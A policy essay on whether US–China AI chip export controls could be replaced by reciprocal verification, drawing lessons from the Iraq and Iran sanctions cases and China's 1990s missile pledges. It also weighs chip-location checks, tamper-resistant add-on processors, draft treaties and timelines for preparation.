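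Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback themselves on August 28, 2025. By then Iran had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and had suspended inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. Davenport (2025) reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that the Europeans offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection duties and dealt with the uranium. But their power to trigger snapback would expire on October 18, so they could not wait long to see what Iran did. On September 19 only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on September 27. Iran then said it would suspend an arrangement to restore inspections, made with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier, so the penalty for refusing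 inspection left the inspectors with even less access.

China, Russia and Iran argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by breaking their own commitments, and had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (The National, 2026) reports that a year later the Council's sanctions committee had no chair and no panel of experts because of that dispute. So the sanctions came back automatically on paper, but two of the countries that would have to enforce them refused to. China had voted for Resolution 2231, including snapback, in 2015. In 2025 it objected to how the Europeans used the mechanism, which leaves open whether it would accept one aimed at itself.

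### Iran in late 2026

A new agreement seemed possible on February 26, 2026, when Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then accept broad IAEA oversight, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, and in June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach agreement on the nuclear program and sanctions. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA expected inspections to resume, but the deadline passed in August without an agreement.

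In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with China, Russia and Niger opposed. Iran said it would accept verification only as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November it was refusing even to discuss monitoring while Trump threatened to attack its nuclear sites. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also worried that someone might misuse information from inspections, and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program. Inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr that quarter. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), they have not been able to account for the near-weapons-grade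 uranium for a year and a half, and they don't know exactly where one enrichment plant is.

Iran now wants the United States to act first. Under its plan for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, Washington would lift recent sanctions and meet other commitments on the first day, and Iran would reopen the strait and start talks on the second, according to Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S.* (2026). On December 5 its foreign minister said that diplomacy was still possible once Tehran was confident that Washington was serious. The war and an American naval blockade may explain Iran's demand that Washington act first better than the events of 2018 do. But Iran also has an obvious reason to reverse the order, because it shipped its uranium abroad before getting relief and lost much of that relief 28 months later.

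### Promises a later government can undo

The deal's designers worked hard to ensure that Iranian cheating would be caught but did almost nothing to keep the United States from leaving. The Senate never approved the deal, and the president provided relief largely by waiving sanctions that stayed in American law. Relief from chip controls would be just as easy to withdraw if it came from a rule like the one on H200s.

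A treaty would be only slightly harder to leave. The Senate had approved the missile treaty with the Soviet Union, but the United States still withdrew from it in 2019 after giving six months' notice. A law lifting the chip controls would reassure Beijing more than a presidential order, because a later president could restore the controls only if existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new law.

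The centrifuges and knowledge Iran had kept also protected it, because they let it rebuild its stock of enriched uranium when sanctions relief stopped. China's equivalent would be its own chip industry, so China has another reason to keep expanding that industry whatever the United States offers.

Both sides could at least limit their losses in 2018, because Iran had been exchanging continuing restraint for continuing sanctions relief and either side could stop if the other did. Beijing and Washington could trade monitoring for rented computing power on the same terms, but not for chips, which Washington could not take back once they were sold.

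### China's missile pledges, 1991 to 2000

Washington and Beijing made a series of similar bargains in the 1990s. The United States wanted China, which was not a member, to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The MTCR has no inspectors and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, is a set of voluntary guidelines with no legal authority.

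Washington could offer China launch business as well as relief from sanctions. Chinese rockets launched commercial satellites cheaply, but most of those satellites were American or had American parts, and needed a US export license to reach the launch site. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned these exports unless the president issued a waiver for each satellite. American satellite makers lobbied for the waivers, much as Nvidia now lobbies to sell chips to China.

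The bargaining went through three rounds:

- In June 1991 Washington imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan. China promised that November to observe the MTCR guidelines, confirmed it in writing in February 1992, and got the sanctions lifted in March.
- In August 1993 Washington imposed sanctions again over technology for Pakistan's M-11 missiles. On October 4, 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, and the sanctions ended the next month.
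- In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish export control rules. Washington waived sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, and said it would resume processing licenses for satellite launches.

The wording became stricter because the two governments had disagreed about what China had promised. China rated the M-11 at slightly under 300 kilometers with an 800-kilogram warhead, and so considered it outside the guidelines. With a 500-kilogram warhead the missile could fly more than 300 kilometers, so the United States wanted the word "inherently" in the 1994 text. That text still left parts and know-how in dispute, and the pledge of 2000 covered them.

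### How well China kept its word

Most of the published evidence on compliance comes from American sources. A Carnegie Endowment chronology (2001) reports that technology transfers continued in 2000. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2005) says that recipients of Chinese weapons technology reportedly included Pakistan and countries that the State Department accused of supporting terrorism. In September 2001, less than a year after the third bargain, the Bush administration imposed sanctions on another Chinese company over missile parts for Pakistan. But China's exports had shifted from complete missiles to components and technical help, and in August 2002 China published missile export regulations with a control list similar to the MTCR's.

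Beijing said that it had kept its promises and that Washington had not. It called the 1993 sanctions unjustified, and Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu told the American ambassador that they left China no choice but to reconsider its commitment to the MTCR. In September 1992, the United States had agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which Beijing considered a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales. Chinese officials also thought it unfair to restrict missiles but not aircraft, which can carry the same weapons and which Western countries prefer to export. The 1993 sanctions came during the dispute over the *Yinhe*, in which American intelligence about the Chinese ship's cargo proved wrong. After 2000, Chinese officials argued that the new pledge did not cover earlier contracts, and complained that the promised satellite licenses had not arrived.

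The two governments had no agreed way to settle any of this. China admitted no inspectors, and American officials relied on intelligence that they mostly kept secret. By the mid-1990s American intelligence agencies believed that Pakistan had complete M-11s, but the State Department held that the evidence fell short. American officials had reasons to avoid a formal ruling that Pakistan had the missiles, since it would have triggered much heavier sanctions and hurt American satellite companies. Inspectors working for both governments might have produced findings that were harder for either to ignore.

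Besides revenue, the launches brought China help from American engineers. Engineers from two US companies helped investigate the 1996 crash of a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite, and the US government later accused both companies of passing on knowledge that could improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department, which made the licenses harder to offer again. Chip sales could also become harder to offer if a buyer turned out to be supplying the Chinese armed forces.

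The National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that China takes the benefits of trade deals and avoids the obligations fits part of this record but does not explain China's later export rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* credits American and other pressure with bringing China into parts of the nonproliferation regimes from 1992. So American pressure helped produce pledges and eventually Chinese law, but each step took years, and companies kept exporting in the meantime. A pacing agreement would have to work faster than that if AI continues to improve at its present rate.

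### Order, reversal and proof

| Case | Exchange | Order | Who could reverse it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Oil exports for disarmament | Iraq had to finish disarming first | Any permanent member of the Council could keep the embargo in place | UN and IAEA inspectors |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief for limits on enrichment | Iran acted, then relief began in stages | The US president, by leaving; Council members, by snapback; Iran, by enriching again | IAEA inspectors |
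| China, 1991–2000 | Sanctions waivers and satellite licenses for restraint in missile exports | China gave a pledge, then Washington lifted sanctions | Either government, at will | American intelligence |

Iraq had the least reason of the three to keep cooperating, because it would get its oil trade back only after meeting every disarmament requirement, and a single hostile member of the Security Council could refuse to accept that it had. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine, but this was humanitarian relief and did not depend on disarmament. Iran and China received benefits along the way, so they had something to lose by stopping.

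Closer inspection did not make an agreement last longer. Iran accepted more inspection than any country that had not lost a war, and the deal broke down because the United States left while Iran was complying. Nobody inspected Chinese exporters, yet the United States and China renewed their missile bargain twice, because American companies wanted cheap launches and China wanted the business. Three such different cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that negotiators should pay as much attention to what each side would lose by leaving as to how well inspectors could catch it cheating.

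Iraq, Iran and China did not need to inspect the United States under these bargains, because they could see for themselves whether sanctions had ended or a satellite had arrived. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, Trump announced it on television. Under a pacing agreement, the United States would also have to restrain work in its own laboratories, and China could not tell from outside whether it was complying.

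## When and how denial could give way to reciprocal monitoring

China would need a way to check American laboratories, but most of the tools that could be ready soon would help Washington track who has American chips and where. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten methods that the Commerce Department, exporters or private auditors could adopt within about a year to enforce export controls. They think the methods could later help monitor an international agreement, and that using them to enforce the controls would be a useful trial. Some would need only small changes to monitor an agreement, but others would need changes that Washington might resist.

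### Export-enforcement tools between equals

One promising method locates a chip by timing its replies. Each advanced chip holds a secret cryptographic key that proves its identity. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with the key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Researchers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

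Nvidia runs the landmarks in its version, which Beijing is unlikely to accept in a treaty because whoever controls the landmarks can falsify the measurements. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could also have a computer elsewhere answer for the chip. China would therefore want its own landmarks near the data centers in Virginia and a say in how manufacturers create and store the keys. The United States would want the same for Huawei's chips. Both governments would need to see the results, whereas under export enforcement the results would go to American companies and officials.

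Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random from a registry and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chips into China would struggle to get them back in time. The checks would cause honest owners little disruption, since data centers already swap out faulty chips. But under a mutual agreement, a company in Virginia would have to send its chips to the Chinese embassy, unless the two governments set up a neutral depot.

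Checks on buyers would be less useful for verifying a pacing agreement. Exporters use them to look for hidden links between a customer and companies on an American blacklist, but the agreement would limit how chips were used, whoever owned them. Audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer would help more, because they could reveal a customer with enough for a large training run.

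Treaty inspectors would also face more capable opponents than smugglers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working replicas of servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A government could deceive inspectors much more effectively. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but couldn't do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers a backdoor added at the factory more dangerous, because it would affect every chip made there. On this view, monitoring devices don't have to resist every attack, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is similar to the standard nuclear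 inspectors use.

### Devices that both sides could trust

An agreement to limit training also needs evidence of what the chips are doing. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor could confirm that the chip had followed agreed rules, or stop it from breaking them.

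Neither country would trust a processor the other had designed alone. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Beijing has already accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in the H20. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the processor together and justify each choice to one another. If they could not cooperate that closely, the device could run everything through both an American processor and a Chinese one, and lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication would be tolerable even if it doubled the extra cost per chip from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent.

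Both countries would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that experts examine a random one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 5,000, it would be over 99 percent.

Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful, because inspectors with physical access can often make up for immature technology. They could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could also restrict the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group could run a finished model but not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and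 inspectors would not have to see any code. Governments that want an agreement soon will therefore have to admit more foreign inspectors than if they waited for better devices.

### A treaty that denies chips to outsiders

An agreement also has to settle who may buy chips. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would stop withholding chips from each other and would together withhold them from countries that did not join.

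The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each member would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto.

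Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the council would have to unanimously approve each sale of chipmaking machines after considering whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Only one of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also controls chipmaking machines.

China would gain a lot from this treaty. It could buy American chips and veto changes to the rules, its inspectors would work inside American data centers, and American laboratories would stop pulling ahead. The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead. In return, China would have to admit American inspectors and let Washington veto its purchases of lithography machines. The treaty would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways of making them. These limits would apply to every member but would hurt Huawei and SMIC most because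 they are behind, and China might never be able to replace Nvidia.

The draft does little about Beijing's fear that American officials would use inspectors' findings to plan new restrictions, because the treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. The provision for surprise inspections is also weak. A government would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. If one did, the other would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers in a case where it especially needed inspectors.

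### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would keep more of the present controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an international agency that would check whether countries regulate frontier AI to a common standard. The agreement's members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met that standard. They would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry. The registry could start with reports from just six companies. Audits and hardware controls would come later.

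Belfield expects the agency to start among American allies. China would probably stay out at first because of general hostility, its objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. If China later met the standard and the agency could verify this, members could sell it chips.

Beijing would get a stated set of conditions for ending the controls, which it does not have now. But it would have had no part in writing them, and American allies would largely decide whether it had met them. Iraq's experience with its oil exports suggests that such an offer is worth little if a rival can refuse to accept the result. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to build frontier AI jointly, and considers including China neither feasible nor desirable. China could therefore comply fully and buy the chips, but still be excluded from the most advanced work.

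Washington would find Belfield's plan easier to accept than the draft treaty, because the United States could keep withholding chips until China complied. The agency would monitor American laboratories too, though Chinese officials would have no direct role until China joined. The plan will appeal less to China as Huawei's output grows, because the only reward it offers is access to foreign chips.

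### When preparation has to start

If American leverage over chips will fade in T years and usable verification will take V years to build and negotiate, preparation has to start within T − V years. If V is larger than T, verification will not be ready before the leverage fades, even if preparation starts now.

V depends on the kind of verification. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspections a little over three years after resuming formal missile talks in 1985, so three years is a reasonable guess for an agreement that relies on inspectors and cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on processor in under two years, and the draft treaty allows one to two more years to fit such devices to existing chips. Harack and colleagues allow five years for a system that could verify rules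 about data-center computation. For controls built into new chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by four years for the chips to spread.

T is harder to estimate because leverage will fade gradually. T might be only two years if Washington enforces the controls poorly and Chinese production grows fast. Four years would take us to the end of 2030, around the earliest China might have its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. If Chinese engineers struggle with those machines for longer, T might be seven years.

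| Kind of verification | V in years | If T is 2 | If T is 4 | If T is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | 3 | 1 year late | 1 year left | 4 years left |
| Processors added to existing chips | 4 | 2 years late | Start now | 3 years left |
| Harack and colleagues' system | 5 | 3 years late | 1 year late | 2 years left |
| Controls built into new chips | 5.5 to 8 | 3.5 to 6 years late | 1.5 to 4 years late | Between 1.5 years left and 1 year late |

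The table assumes that diplomats negotiate while engineers work. If the three years of talks began only after engineers had fitted the add-on processors, V would be seven years instead of four, and preparation would be late or due immediately in every case.

On the middle estimate of T, Washington and Beijing have about a year to start preparing for inspections, and it is already too late to finish the more advanced systems before American leverage fades. An agreement would therefore have to begin with inspectors and add those systems later. Both governments would find this hard, because they would have to accept the most intrusive methods at the start, before they had built up much trust.

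The rule sets a deadline only for preparation. Engineers can build devices and test sites while the controls stay in place. Starting too early would waste some government money, but starting too late could leave Washington with nothing to trade by the time verification works, so uncertainty about T is a reason to start early. Denial could then give way to monitoring between V and T years from now, when the tools work and the controls still matter.

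Some deadlines could come before T. Inspectors will have more unrecorded Chinese chips to trace every year. If laboratories train a model that can do most AI research by itself, limiting new training will no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to check what the finished model was doing, which the draft treaty's commentary describes as much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

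The controls may also change both T and V. Strict enforcement could lengthen T by slowing China down, or shorten it by driving Chinese companies to Huawei. It could also lengthen V if it made Beijing slower to negotiate.

### What might prompt the switch

A cap on training depends most on whether verification is ready. The two governments could test this by having one side try to hide a training run at a trial site while the other looks for it. But Washington could sell some chips before verification of a cap is ready. Harack and colleagues think an agreement to share AI chips could be verified today, if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse.

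Washington might also switch if the compute gap narrowed, since the controls would be achieving less. But a narrowing gap would work badly as a formal condition. If Washington promised to negotiate once the ratio fell to, say, five to one, Beijing would have a reason to keep building chips and wait. The two governments would also disagree about the ratio, and American leverage would have faded by the time it fell that far. A narrowing gap is more useful as a warning that T is getting shorter.

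Governments may act only after an alarming incident, and the draft treaty calls for measures that leaders could adopt quickly once they became worried. An incident might overcome political resistance in both countries within days, but it would not make untested devices work. If one happened in 2027, the governments could send inspectors to known sites and switch machines off, but they would have trouble proving what the remaining machines were computing. Each government might also blame the other, especially if they had not agreed beforehand on how to investigate.

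### A staged exchange

The draft treaty includes a gradual path that starts with joint statements and disclosures and reaches binding limits later. The two governments could add chips to a similar sequence, first telling each other how many AI chips they have and where their largest data centers are. They might start with sites above 10 megawatts. Satellites can already find these, so each government could check the other's list without learning many new locations.

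The governments could exchange the lists through the AI dialogue they set up in September. That would widen its agenda, because the American proposal left out export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China would be more exposed at this point, since an accurate count of Huawei's chips would help Washington plan its restrictions. To offset this, Washington could promise not to add chip controls while the declarations continued.

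Trial inspections would come next. Each country would open one ordinary data center that held no secret models, with the same notice and the same number of foreign inspectors. The inspectors would count chips, install cameras and try out devices from both countries. The risks would be roughly equal, because each side would be admitting possible spies to a site it had chosen for its lack of secrets. Researchers have begun to prepare for such work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

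If the trials went well, Washington could license a small lot of chips, perhaps 5,000 H200s, for a monitored Chinese data center. An American data center of similar size would be monitored in the same way. At 40 percent of their top speed, 5,000 H200s would need about 580 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the lot would add little to China's ability to train a frontier model. Washington would send another lot only after inspectors had had full access for an agreed period, such as three months.

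The United States would now be more exposed, because it could not take the chips back. China would rely on a supply that Washington could stop. If Beijing kept refusing H200s, Washington might have to offer memory instead, which would help Huawei make more chips outside the monitored site. The AI Overwatch Act, if it became law, would make it harder to offer newer chips.

Wider relief from export controls would follow only when both countries had accepted a cap on training and inspectors could monitor all the large sites. Washington would then lift most controls on finished chips, though it might keep those on chipmaking machines for longer, as the draft treaty does. Both sides would be heavily exposed, because the United States would have given up much of its advantage in chips and China would have opened its AI industry to a country that could still withhold the machines China needed to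 make its own chips.

The two governments would also have to agree on what would trigger snapback. If a council had to declare a violation, China could veto the declaration. If Washington could decide alone, Beijing might reject the decision, as it did when European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran. A simpler trigger might cause fewer disputes. Export licenses could lapse whenever inspectors lost access to a declared site for more than 72 hours, whatever the reason.

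China would need equivalent protection against American violations. If the United States shut out Chinese inspectors or stopped chip shipments while China was complying, Beijing could halt American inspections and restore the rare-earth controls it suspended in 2025. Each country would then lose something valuable by leaving the agreement, unlike the United States when it left the Iran nuclear deal.

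### Chips that cannot be recalled

Opponents of such an exchange can object that China would keep every chip delivered before the agreement collapsed. It could cooperate until it had the chips it wanted and then expel the inspectors. Delivering the chips in small lots would only partly reduce this risk, because the lots add up. Twenty lots of 5,000 would give China 100,000 H200s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

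The draft treaty restricts AI chips less tightly than chipmaking machines because it treats the risk from chips as temporary. Chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep making new ones. But a few years may be long enough to do serious harm if AI is improving quickly.

Manufacturers could instead build chips that need regular permission to keep working. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. Washington could stop renewing the licenses if China broke the agreement, but Beijing would be buying chips that the United States could disable. The draft treaty suggests making this power mutual, either by letting each country disable the other's clusters or by requiring both to approve the continued use of every new chip. American companies and the Pentagon would probably object to giving China that power. Aarne and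 Petrie also warn that one side could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

Another option in the draft treaty is to keep the chips in a third country whose government would seize them or cut off access if either side withdrew. Chinese companies would use them over the internet, much as they rented chips abroad before the November rule. Beijing and Washington might have trouble agreeing on a host, because each would want one that could withstand pressure from the other.

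Inspectors could also restrict the connections between exported chips so that the chips were useful mainly for running finished models. China could expel the inspectors and rewire the site, but it would need time and new equipment, and Washington would know that the agreement had ended.

None of these measures lets Washington recover the chips, so American officials would have to decide how many they were willing to lose. They should compare that number with how many China already gets through smuggling. Smugglers may have delivered more than a million restricted chips, many times the 100,000 in this example, and no inspector monitors how they are used. To misuse chips at a monitored site, China would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and Washington would have a chance of noticing.
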